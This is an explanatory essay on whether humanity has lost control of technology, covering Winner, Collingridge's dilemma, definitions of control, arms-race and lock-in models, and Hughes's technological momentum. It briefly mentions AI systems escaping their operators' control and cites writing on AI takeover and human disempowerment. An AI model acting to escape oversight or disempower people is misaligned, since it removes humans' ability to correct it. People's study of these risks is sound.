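# Has humanity lost control of technology, and if so, when?

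## What is claimed, and by whom?

For about two hundred years, philosophers, novelists, economists and engineers have argued over whether anyone controls technology. Technology here means tools, techniques and the know-how to make and use them, including ways of producing food and organising work, so a wheat field and an assembly line both count. The argument is about its direction, meaning which technologies people develop and adopt, in what order and how fast, and how everyone lives as a result. In its simplest form, the claim is that people choose individual tools but nobody chooses the direction of technology as a whole.

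In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner retells a study by Pertti Pelto of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the region for fishing trips. The herders soon bought snowmobiles to replace their skis and dog sleds, which let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, as they had wanted. But they also stopped spending the winters close to their animals, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank sharply, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. The machines cost cash to buy and run, so many families sold their stock and gave up herding. A society of rough equals quickly became one with clear winners and losers.

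Every purchase in that story was deliberate, and nobody picked the result. Winner makes the same point about oil tankers. When one breaks up on the rocks, decades of technical and social change lie behind the accident, and yet, looking back, "we do not remember having been consulted." The claim about humanity is the same thought on the largest scale, with farming or steam power in place of the snowmobile. (The Skolts are only a partial model for it. They got their machines from outside, so their case can't tell us whether the people who designed and sold snowmobiles were steering anything.)

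In current debate, "loss of control" usually refers more narrowly to an AI system that its operators can no longer restrain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from people losing control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, which can happen without any machine gaining control. For example, every car in a city can obey its driver while the city fills with traffic jams that no driver wanted. Conversely, a robot can go out of control in a factory whose owners and government know exactly where they are taking the industry.

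The two ideas are easily confused, perhaps because stories about rebellious machines are so old. Zimmerman (2026), in Palladium Magazine, compares the fear of AI to tales, much older than computers, of inventions that turn on their makers. Winner interprets the life in fiction's living machines as a symbol of human activity that people have handed over to their technology and then meet again as something foreign.

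### Never, once, or still

Some hold that humanity never controlled technology, some that it had control and lost it at some date, and others that it still has control, perhaps more than before. The first two views agree that humanity lacks control now but disagree about whether it ever had it.

Edward Lee, in *Are We Losing Control?*, holds that we never had control of technology, and the physicist Tom Murphy, in Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022), compares history to a fairground ride with an ornamental steering wheel. The bluntest recent version is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it reaching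 the valley floor. In support, it cites inventions that two people reached separately. For instance, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The three write on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have a stake in readers finding resistance pointless, which doesn't refute them but is a reason to check their examples carefully.

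Other writers name a turning point. Susan Blackmore, in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, goes back furthest. She compares the first species able to imitate behaviour to Pandora, who opened the box and could not close it. Once copying starts, she argues, culture evolves whether or not anyone wants it to. She puts that moment at about 2 million years ago in an abstract for the Cybernetics Society's *30th Annual Conference*. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives farming as his example of a momentous change that no one chose. Gowdy (2019), in *Our hunter-gatherer future*, ties the great change in human life to the Holocene, the geological epoch that began about 12,000 years ago, after some 300,000 years of foraging. The political theorist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), points to the modern state and the company. The economist Robert Heilbroner,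 whom Winner quotes, confined the problem to one historical epoch, in which technical change had broken loose while the means of guiding it were still rudimentary.

| Event | Rough date | Proponent | What the proponent points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early toolmaking and culture | About 2 million years ago | Blackmore | Imitation set off an evolution of culture that nobody could call back |
| Farming | From about 12,000 years ago | Assadi | Competition between communities spread a way of life that no one had chosen |
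| States and companies | From the 17th century | Runciman | People handed decisions to artificial bodies that outlive and outweigh them |
| Industrialisation | About 200 years ago | Heilbroner | Technical change outran every agency that might have guided it |

These dates do not all mark a loss in the same sense. Showing that control was lost requires showing both that nobody controlled a change and that somebody had been in control until then. Assadi, for example, thinks that global coordination was impossible in the Stone Age. On his account, the spread of farming is an early and very large example of missing control, and it would be a stretch to read it as the point when control ended.

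Others deny that humanity has lost control. In *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues that people have steered technology before and may be able to do it again. Francis Bacon held a grander form of this confidence in the seventeenth century, when he wanted science to extend human dominion over nature. If dominion over nature is the measure, control has grown enormously since then. Winner accepts that this power has grown, but he worries that the technologies behind it are themselves hard to control, so greater power over nature may come with less control over our tools.

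Karl Marx doesn't fit neatly into any of these families. In his account, as Winner explains, the capitalist class still controls technology, and workers are helpless because the owners have that power, even though he described factory machinery as a monster that confronts the worker like an alien force. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, made a similar objection to talk of people in the grip of their weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." If Marx and Melman are right, some people do control technology, and claiming that nobody does excuses them from responsibility. A defender of the claim can reply that control by a class or a ministry is still not control by humanity, which makes the dispute one about whose control is meant.

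### Winner's *Autonomous Technology*

The worry that humanity has lost control of technology predates Winner. He listed writers who shared it, from Thomas Carlyle onwards, and took his key term from the French thinker Jacques Ellul. He complained that political theorists had seldom studied technology itself, and had instead treated it as part of economic history or left it to technicians. In his book, he gathered scattered reports of runaway technology and asked what, if anything, was true in them.

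Winner defines "autonomous technology" as a general label for all ideas and observations that technology is somehow out of human control, so using the term doesn't commit anyone to believing that it is. Some of these ideas and observations concern a long process of change that gradually remakes the human world. Others concern large systems, such as weapons programmes and power networks, that seem to grow by their own momentum. Still others concern a single person dwarfed by equipment that he or she cannot live without. Winner also counts more than machines as technology, so a bureaucracy can be out of control in his sense, as can a missile system. He distinguishes apparatus (the physical devices), technique (skills and procedures), organisation (factories, armies, bureaucracies) and networks that join people and devices over great distances.

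Winner calls the idea that technology is out of human control "patently bizarre" if taken literally, because machines have no wishes to follow. But he was struck by how many level-headed people, in largely unrelated fields, kept repeating it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, for example, wrote that technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control, because nations strong in science had come to dominate and so nations with no scientific tradition had to take up science as well. When so many such people say something so odd, Winner thinks, some everyday assumption has probably stopped matching their experience.

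He finds problems with three assumptions: that people understand what they have made, that they control it, and that a tool is neutral, good or bad only according to its use. He argues that knowledge has become so specialised that an expert grasps only a small segment of the technology around him, and most people are helpless when a machine breaks. Big systems expand in ways that make talk of "controlled use" unconvincing. On neutrality, he asks who would say that industrial technologies were neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

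A widespread belief can be wrong, and this one can also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, spoke at his Nuremberg trial of the dangers of unleashed technology, and later offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse but finds it telling that so many people in Europe and America could make sense of it. He also grants that the idea has sometimes been associated with fascist philosophies. His stated aim is to "demystify the issues rather than to dismiss or debunk them". That seems right, because dismissing the whole theme would also mean dismissing the case of the herders and their snowmobiles.

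His own diagnosis is milder than the book's title suggests. He argues that new technologies, like laws, set the terms on which people live, but that societies adopt them piecemeal and mostly without the debate they give to laws. He calls this "somnambulism" and prefers that word to determinism. A sleepwalker might wake up, so his diagnosis allows that people could control technology even though they don't.

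### Four ideas that recur in the dispute

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Winner reduces the strong form to two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of everything else in it, and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. For example, once most people in a town own cars, shops may move to the outskirts, and soon a family needs a car to buy groceries. A determinist would say that cars caused this change.

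The opposing view, social shaping, holds that social groups, interests and values determine what form a technology takes. Its defenders would ask who paid for the same town's ring road, who closed its tram line and who gave the shops permission to move. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, social shaping is the dominant view among scholars, but almost every influential American who speaks about AI describes it as at some level out of control.

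One can claim that nobody chooses technology's course without being a determinist. Winner's alternative is "technological drift", in which many innovations interact in ways no one foresaw and carry society towards a quite uncertain destination. Barnett and colleagues think the destination is fixed, while someone who believes in drift thinks it could have been nearly anything. They agree only that nobody picked it. Evidence that history might have gone differently therefore counts against the idea of a fixed destination, but is much weaker evidence against drift.

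Many separate choices can add up to something nobody chose, partly because of the collective action problem, in which each party gains by an act that leaves all of them worse off when all do it. A buyer who picks a heavier car is safer in a collision with a lighter one. If everybody buys heavier cars, the advantage cancels out and they all pay for more fuel. Assadi gives nuclear disarmament as an example with higher stakes. Rivalry also creates what this literature calls competitive pressure, the penalty that a person, firm or society faces for refusing something that strengthens its rivals.

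In cultural evolution, what people know and do changes because they copy practices with variations, and some practices survive over others. Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who concluded that the sea fashions the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, and a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Over time the boats get better, even if no builder could explain why the good hulls are good.

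Blackmore draws a far stronger conclusion from copying. In the National Humanities Center's *Temes* (2010), she argues that machines now copy, vary and select digital information on their own, and that people who think they control this new world are only "stepping stones" towards it. Alain's boats show only that a design can improve without a designer who understands it. They don't settle whether the builders of Brittany could have built something else if they had met and agreed on it.

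## What would count as control?

The Skolt herders controlled which snowmobiles they bought but not what became of herding. Saying anything more exact, especially about humanity, requires a definition of control. Chin and colleagues complain that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. By their definition, a person or group is in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or any of several such states.

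Each part of the definition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, even though anyone who wants the sun to come up tomorrow will get their wish. A lottery winner did not control the draw. Faster-than-light travel is not an attainable goal for anyone, though technology keeps changing what is attainable. A trip to the moon was unattainable for most of history but had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century. Setting the goal matters as much as reaching it. A child who excels at hobbies her parents picked is good at achieving goals, but her parents set them.

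The words "foregone conclusion" matter a great deal in this dispute. If Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are right that technology's course is already fixed, then the fact that people wanted cheap aluminium and got it doesn't show that humanity was steering. (Strictly, Chin and colleagues have in mind outcomes that arrive without anyone acting, and aluminium needs smelters. But the same thought carries over to groups. If something would have happened whatever the group as a whole decided, its happening is no evidence that the group controlled it.)

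Some social theorists would reject the idea of control altogether. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. They recommend watching how the system works and shaping the conditions under which it runs. Chin and colleagues reply that this is close to what they mean by control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep. The reply seems fair, and it sets a reasonable standard, since humanity could steer technology without anyone commanding every laboratory.

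### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, drawing heavily on cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves through feedback.

Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. A tourist who hits a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight, or go home and leave the next day. If he insists on his original route, he may lose the whole holiday. A deadlocked parliament still exists, but it can't set goals until the deadlock ends.

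Control also takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat repeatedly reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heat if the room is too cold. Any step can fail. A political party may rely on an old poll, a commander may freeze over too many options, or a doctor may prescribe the right antibiotic but get it too late. Whoever decides also needs a good model of what they are trying to affect, or they can't tell what their actions will do.

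The loop needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, a requirement the cybernetician Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". A heater that copes with a mild winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless in any weather. Only the capacity that a system will actually use matters, so a powerful heater locked at half power counts as a weak one.

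Lastly, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company depends on drivers who want to finish their rounds, and it may offer a bonus to make sure they do. It needn't care whether a driver is learning the guitar after work. Rules that keep the parts working toward the whole's goals also limit what the parts can do, so a driver who must follow a fixed route is stuck when a road closes.

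### Ten farms and their groundwater

Suppose ten farms draw on the same groundwater, and rain puts back 80 tanks of water a year. With shallow pumps, each farm takes 8 tanks a year, so the water level stays the same. Then a dealer offers a deep pump that can lift 15. Each extra tank earns the farm that pumps it $100 in crops, but it also lowers the water, which adds $200 to later pumping costs, or $20 for each of the ten farms. Leaving aside the price of the pump, a farm that takes 7 extra tanks earns $700 and bears $140 of the added cost. It is $560 better off than with the old pump, whatever the other nine do. If all ten buy the pump for this reason, each earns an extra $700 but bears $1,400 in added costs, and the water falls by 70 tanks a year.

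Each farmer still controls a good deal. Chin and colleagues match plausible goals with systems that can reliably achieve them, where a "system" can be anything from a pump to a government. Someone is in control of a goal if at least one such system is within their reach. The farmer's new pump gives her control over growing more tomatoes this summer, but she has no system that can reliably ensure her well will have water in twenty years.

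The farms as a group do worse. All ten farmers may want the water to last, but they have no way to adopt that as a common goal or to revise it. Anybody can detect the trouble by lowering a weighted string down a well. But nobody can decide how much the ten should pump in total, so there is no decision to carry out. The ten could end the decline tomorrow by going back to 8 tanks each, yet a farm that does so alone gives up $560 and cuts the yearly shortfall only from 70 tanks to 63. Like the locked heater, the group has a capacity that it will not use. The goals of the parts don't fit either, because each farm's plan for the summer drains the water they all need.

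Now suppose the farms have a council that can set limits. The council sets a goal of keeping the water level steady, puts a meter on every pump, allots each farm 8 tanks and charges $100 for every tank above that. An extra tank is worth only $80 to the farm that pumps it, so overpumping no longer pays. When rain replaces only 60 tanks during a drought, the council cuts the allotment to 6. The group now meets all four requirements while still using the same deep pumps.

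The farmers could lose control again if some of them tampered with the meters, or if an eleventh farm outside the council's boundary tapped the same water. Each farmer has also given up some control over this summer, since she can no longer decide alone how much to pump, in exchange for some control over the next twenty years.

### Is humanity in the driver's seat?

Chin and colleagues say that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed loop of sensing and acting, and that its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and copy one another. That sounds like the ten farms before they had a council. It is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history in setting and achieving its goals.

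They do offer a way to connect the two. On their account, a group can have goals that nobody announced. No one founded mathematics to discover mathematical truths, but anyone who watches mathematicians work will conclude that the field has that aim and pursues it well. A system also doesn't need a designer to function. By the same reasoning, one could conclude from people becoming better fed and living longer that humanity wanted this and got it. Chin and colleagues read some religious history this way. In their telling, Christianity began to flourish in Rome during a third-century plague because Christians nursed the sick whom pagans left to die, and people saw that the new faith set better goals. They also point to the United Nations' development goals and to the recovery of the ozone layer after countries banned the chemicals that damaged it.

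This method makes it too easy to infer goals. An observer who watched the ten farms drain their groundwater could use it to infer that they had set out to drain it. If whatever humanity does counts as what it wanted, then humanity could never lose control. The inference needs some check that doesn't depend on the result, such as what people said they wanted beforehand, or whether they changed course when things went wrong. Mathematics passes, because mathematicians withdraw a proof when someone finds a flaw in it. The Roman example is weaker because, if Christians simply survived the plague more often, their faith could have spread without anyone comparing it with the alternatives, much as good hulls spread among the boatbuilders of Brittany.

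The two statements are compatible if the remark about the driver's seat is read modestly. Chin and colleagues make it while discussing people who would like AI to succeed humanity, and in that context it means that humans, not machines, have so far made the decisions that shaped history. That is true, but it was also true of the farms before the council, when only farmers operated the pumps. It remains an open question whether humanity as a whole could control where those decisions led.

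### Who are "we"?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity avoids this if it governs itself by democratic consultation, but also if one human dictator decides everything on a whim. This definition suits Bales's question, which is what would change if AI systems took over. For the question of whether humanity lost control of technology, though, it sets far too low a bar for control, because humanity counts as having influence even if only one person in eight billion has any.

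At the other extreme, "we" could mean every person. Then one objector would be enough to show that "we" did not choose something, and no large group would ever have controlled anything. "Most people" is a more reasonable definition, but a majority can want something and have no means of bringing it about, as was true of the farmers. Governments do have the means, but there are nearly two hundred of them, each with its own rivals, and some are accountable to almost no one. An elite of investors, officials and engineers may have more influence over technology than most governments, but it may be just as divided.

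Whether people control a technology often depends on which people you mean. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* starts with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his chores and can't make it stop. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, liked the story and took from it the lesson that people who build such machines may get what they asked for rather than what they wanted. The essay points out that this story takes the designer's point of view, and compares it with one by the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity about a teenager called Jessica. She has an old hand-me-down laptop, no money for security software and no time to learn about free alternatives, and intruders end up recording her through her own camera. Perhaps nobody meant to fail her, but computer security developed to serve armies and large organisations, and its tools suit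 them. A general and Jessica could therefore disagree about whether people control computers.

Sometimes one person gains control without anyone else losing it. Bales distinguishes power *over* people, meaning the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients who recover can do more too. In other cases, some people gain control and others lose it through the same event. When a government dams a river, it may gain control over floods and electricity for a whole country, while the villagers in the valley lose their fields and any say in where they live. When drivers form a union, they gain some control over their working day and their company loses some. So a claim that "we" lost control on a certain date may be true of the villagers but not of the country as a whole.

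*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* separates cases in which power gathers in a few hands from cases in which every party loses at once, like nations in an arms race that none of them wanted. Only the second kind supports the claim that nobody is in control of technology, because in the first kind the few who hold power may well be controlling it, as Marx thought.

Technology also affects people who are not yet born. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, whom Bales quotes, observed that whoever cultivates land or poisons a forest decides the possibilities and burdens of later generations. Even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would leave those generations out. They cannot have a say in advance under any standard of control, but some standards at least leave them room to undo what their ancestors did.

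### Stronger and weaker standards

Once it is clear who "we" are, the remaining question is how much "we" must be able to do. Several possible standards follow, with the car as an example.

| Standard | What the group must be able to do | What it would mean for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence | Keep the decisions in human hands | People make, sell, buy and regulate cars |
| Choice of design | Decide which form a technology takes | Requiring seat belts or electric motors |
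| Pace | Speed up or slow down its spread | Licensing a fixed number of new cars a year |
| Veto | Keep it out altogether | Never allowing private cars |
| Reversal | Give it up once it is in use | Closing roads and rebuilding tramways |
| Foresight | Know the main results in advance | Predicting smog and suburbs in 1908 |

These standards differ in kind as well as in difficulty. Foresight alone isn't control, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse but can't prevent it. A single country with many buyers can often get manufacturers everywhere to change a design. A worldwide veto is much harder, because one country's refusal to join may defeat it. Reversal poses a different problem, because by the time people want to give up a technology, they may have built their lives around it.

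Some standards of control settle the question before anyone looks at the evidence. Humanity never had control if that means foreseeing every important result, and hasn't lost it yet if it means only that people make the decisions. Asking when control was lost is only interesting under standards between these two, where the answer could have changed over time.

Assadi instead proposes a standard based on where the world ends up. He contrasts a chosen future with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future counts as chosen only if it lies in the "bargaining range" of the dominant actors before it began, roughly the set of deals they could all have accepted. It doesn't have to be anyone's favourite outcome. Suppose half the farmers wanted to pump 6 tanks a year and half wanted to pump 10. A settlement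 at 8 would still count as chosen, though it disappoints everyone a little. Dry wells would not, because no farmer would have agreed to them.

The definition doesn't say that unchosen futures are bad, and it doesn't condemn all competition. Firms can compete in a chosen future if someone set up the market on purpose. (Assadi finds it hard to see how the future could be chosen without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defence.)

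Assadi's standard has two limitations. It covers only the *dominant* actors, so if three big farms run the valley, a future that suits them counts as chosen even if it ruins the other seven. It also depends on what those actors would have accepted, not on whether they could have brought it about. If blind rivalry happened to produce an outcome that everyone would have accepted, it would pass Assadi's test but fail that of Chin and colleagues, who don't count success by chance. An advantage of Assadi's standard is that historians can sometimes apply it. The evidence of what people wanted may be enough to show that they would never have agreed to what happened, even if they had no institution through which to refuse.

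Assadi adds in a footnote that choosing the future would require knowing a great deal about the long-run consequences of different actions, and he leaves open whether anyone could know that much.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. Early in the life of a technology, people know too little to steer it, and by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He used the car as an example. In 1908 there were few cars, so it would have been fairly easy to change how people built and used them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today everyone knows about the harm, and changing course is slow and expensive.

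Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets this out as a formal argument:

1. Either a technology is young, and nobody knows what to change, or it is mature, and change is expensive, difficult and slow.
2. If it is young, control is not possible.
3. If it is mature, control is not feasible.
4. So control is either not possible or not feasible.

Change becomes hard partly because technologies come to depend on one another. Replacing the car would mean replacing petrol stations, out-of-town shops and many jobs. Companies and workers also come to benefit from keeping things as they are. The result is lock-in, where a technology is so hard to abandon that people keep using it even if they wouldn't choose it again.

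Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also stresses. He advised people to stop relying on prediction and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Many small power stations, for example, leave more options open than a few large ones. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in cases as different as tower blocks and the American space shuttle. He also named competition as an obstacle, because rivals may put all their effort into perfecting one design and stop exploring others. The farmers' council more or less follows his advice. It didn't have to predict the drought because it could change the limit when the drought came.

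Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can know how much to spend on it without making some predictions. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because no one expected the pollution. So Collingridge's advice depends on some of the foresight that he says people lack. Croy instead denies premise 1, arguing that prediction comes in degrees and that many technologies are neither wholly mysterious nor wholly fixed. For example, the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

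The historical record gives Croy some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread, but rejects the extreme claim that control is impossible. One reason is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. Even a novel engine produces exhaust with known chemistry, and regulators already have tools for dealing with it. Regulators tend to act late and then catch up. In the United States, estimated yearly deaths from the pollution of coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

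But the same article finds that risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people and institutions respond to a technology, or when the technology is a broad capability with no definite use. Generative AI may be an example, since many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). The direction of technology includes how it changes the way people live, which depends mostly on how people and institutions respond to it. Although cleaner exhaust shows that a society can choose among designs, it doesn't show that the society could have decided whether to build its towns around the car.

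### What a date of loss requires

Suppose the farmers' council had kept the groundwater level steady for thirty years, and a court then took away its power to charge for overpumping. Every farm pumps more, and the level starts to fall. The group lost control when the court ruled. Anyone who wants to date humanity's loss of control over technology has to show that humanity once had control, that it lost the means of control at a particular time, and that the results changed afterward.

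Anyone who claims that humanity lost control at a particular date must show that it had control before then. Showing that life was better or that technology changed more slowly isn't enough. Slow change may only mean that nobody was able to change anything. If Lee is right that humanity never had control, no proposed date meets this requirement.

Anyone who dates the loss of control must also show that humanity had no control afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1 that varies over time, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A date of loss needn't meet such a strict test, since people could have lost control and still regain it in future. But if they had already regained it a century later, the date would mark an interruption. And because control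 comes in degrees, a fall from a lot to a little would show that control had shrunk, but not that it had gone.

Finally, the event must explain the change. If the water had begun to fall five years before the court's ruling because an eleventh farm had started pumping, the ruling would not mark when control was lost, even if it made things worse.

A claim that humanity has lost control has to apply the same standard to the same group before and after the supposed loss. Comparing a band of thirty people who could settle their own rules in an evening with eight billion who can't agree on a treaty doesn't do this, because the groups are different. The band may have lost some control when it became part of a larger society. But humanity could have lost control only if all the bands together once had it, and that needs separate evidence.

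## How can a technology spread that nobody chose?

The ten farmers bought deep pumps because a pump was profitable whatever the neighbours did, and the water level fell although nobody wanted it to. Countries can get into the same position. A technology can also spread without rivalry. The people who use it may have slightly more surviving children than those who don't, or a society may choose it for good reasons and then find that it can't give it up.

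### Two rivals and a weapon

Suppose two countries, North and South, can each adopt a new missile. The table shows each country's score for each outcome, and higher scores are better.

| | South abstains | South adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **North abstains** | 3 each | North 1, South 4 |
| **North adopts** | North 4, South 1 | 2 each |

North's government doesn't know what South will do, but adopting gets it one more point either way. If South abstains, North gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If South adopts, North gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. South's government can reason the same way, so both adopt and get 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each government decided only whether to have missiles itself, and neither chose a world in which both have them.

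Small changes to the numbers change the result. If adopting alone were worth only 2.5, perhaps because a country that did so would lose its allies, North would do best to abstain as long as South did, and trust would be enough for both to abstain. If abstaining alone were worth 2.5, perhaps because mountains protect both countries, a country whose rival had adopted would do better to abstain. So two rivals both owning a weapon doesn't prove that they faced this kind of dilemma.

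The outcome may also change if the choice is repeated. Suppose the two countries face it every year, and each will abstain until the other adopts. A country that adopts first gets one point more in the first year than if it had kept abstaining, and one point less in every later year, so after three years it has 8 points instead of 9. That may be enough to deter it, provided its rival can detect the missiles and a one-year lead isn't enough to win a war.

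Governments also act on the payoffs they expect, which may differ from the real ones. Two governments that both overrate a missile will race for it just as hard as if it worked. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and warns military historians against adopting the same view.

### A population that grows slightly faster

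Suppose two ways of life exist side by side, and 1% of people follow the newer one. Children live as their parents did, and nobody switches. The newer group grows 0.1% a year faster, perhaps because a few more of its children survive.

The easiest way to work out what happens is to follow the ratio of adopters to everyone else. It starts at 1 to 99. For adopters to make up 99% of the population, it has to reach 99 to 1, which means growing by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. If *s* is the yearly growth advantage, then

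years needed = ln(9,801) / *s* ≈ 9.19 / *s*

where ln is the natural logarithm. An advantage of 0.1% (*s* = 0.001) gives about 9,200 years, and an advantage of 0.5% gives about 1,840.

After the first thousand years at 0.1%, the adopters are still less than 3% of the population. Their share rises fastest at the halfway point, and even then it gains only about 0.6 percentage points in 25 years. No one would notice this in a lifetime. By the end, nearly everyone lives in the new way without anyone having changed their mind.

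A new way of life can spread without being more pleasant than the old one. A practice that left more surviving children would spread even if it made everyone's old age miserable, and some writers explain the spread of farming this way.

But a 0.1% advantage would disappear if one adopter in a thousand went back to the old way each year, and the new way would never take over. Slow selection can therefore override people's wishes only where switching back is hard, for instance because the other group has lost its land or the adopters have forgotten the old skills. Larger advantages are harder to cancel. If firms that use some machine grow 10% a year faster than firms that don't, they go from 1% to 99% of an industry in about 92 years, even if no firm copies another.

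### One defector among two hundred

A technology can also arrive when almost every government is against it. Suppose 200 governments decide independently, and each has a 98% chance of abstaining. The chance that all of them abstain is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the chance that at least one adopts the technology is about 98%. For even a 50% chance that none adopts it, each government's chance of abstaining would have to be more than 99.6%.

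Whether other countries follow a defector depends on what it gains. If one country permits an unusual kind of cosmetic surgery, the other 199 can carry on as before. But if it acquires a powerful weapon, its neighbours may be in the same position as North and South, and their reluctance may no longer be enough to stop them from acquiring it too.

The 98% figure depends heavily on the number of parties. If only ten could adopt the technology, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. Ten may be more realistic than 200 for inventing something new. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) cites an estimate that the seven largest industrialised countries accounted for about 84% of the world's research and development spending in 1995.

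The assumption that governments decide independently matters just as much. In practice they watch one another, sign treaties and share taboos. In the extreme case, where all 200 make one shared decision with a 0.98 probability of abstaining, the chance that any of them adopts is only 2%. Influence can also encourage adoption, since a first adopter may persuade others that the technology is safe or normal.

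### Lock-in and technological momentum

People can also choose a technology freely and later be unable to leave it. Suppose 1,000 households in a town all own the same kind of video player. A new kind with a better picture is worth $100 to each household, compared with $80 for the old one. Each household also gains 10 cents for every household in town with the same kind of player, because they can swap tapes. Each household now gets $180 of value, and would get $200 if everyone had the new player. But a household that switches alone gets only about $100, so nobody switches. If more than 400 households switched together, the rest would follow.

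This lock-in is easier to escape than an arms race. The households only have to find a way to move together, because none of them would want to go back once the whole town had moved. In the arms race, North and South would each be tempted to break an agreement.

*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) gives two familiar examples: VHS tapes, which came to dominate the rival Betamax format, and the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlasted competitors such as the Dvorak layout. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said that claims about early choices fixing the path of technology are probably overstated. Some people think early investment could have put the world on a path of electric cars or wind power. Dafoe suspects that costs and benefits usually matter more than who invested first, so we would often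 have ended up on much the same path.

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, developed a broader idea called technological momentum. As in Collingridge's dilemma, a technology is easiest to shape while it is young. Hughes added that a mature technology increasingly shapes the society around it, and he was especially interested in what makes a mature system hard to change.

Much of that weight is people and institutions. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes counts utility managers, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as parts of an electric power system, along with turbines and high-voltage lines. A bank that has lent money for a power station wants people to keep buying electricity, and so does an engineer who has spent years learning to run one. *Momentum* adds that large systems tend to absorb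 their surroundings as they expand. For instance, big companies buy small suppliers and try to control their workers' unions.

Growing systems also create problems that call for further inventions. During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later added electric motors, both of which disturbed the magnetic compass. As naval guns gained range, a small compass error made them miss by more. Hughes calls such a weak point a "reverse salient", after a stretch of a military front that has fallen behind the rest. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on this one, with money from a naval arms race, and by the eve of the First World War they had produced the gyrocompass, which magnetism doesn't affect. Iron hulls had helped create a need for gyrocompasses that the people who ordered the first of those hulls had not chosen.

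Hughes's evidence points away from the idea that systems grow by a logic of their own. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated electricity supply with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, and its electricity was expensive. British engineers were as good as American ones. The difference arose because Parliament had passed laws that kept electricity companies within the boundaries of local governments, some of them medieval in origin, so that those governments could regulate or buy the companies.

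*Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999), which opens a book on the social shaping of technology, retells a similar case from Hughes's study of the German chemical industry. I. G. Farben and its predecessors learned to combine chemicals with hydrogen at high pressure, and used the method to make ammonia, then wood alcohol and finally petrol from coal. Each step apparently led to the next. But the American firm Du Pont also took up ammonia and wood alcohol, and did not see petrol as the natural next step. Farben's expertise made that step possible, and the German state made it attractive because it was preparing for war and wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off.

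### Dafoe's types of determinism

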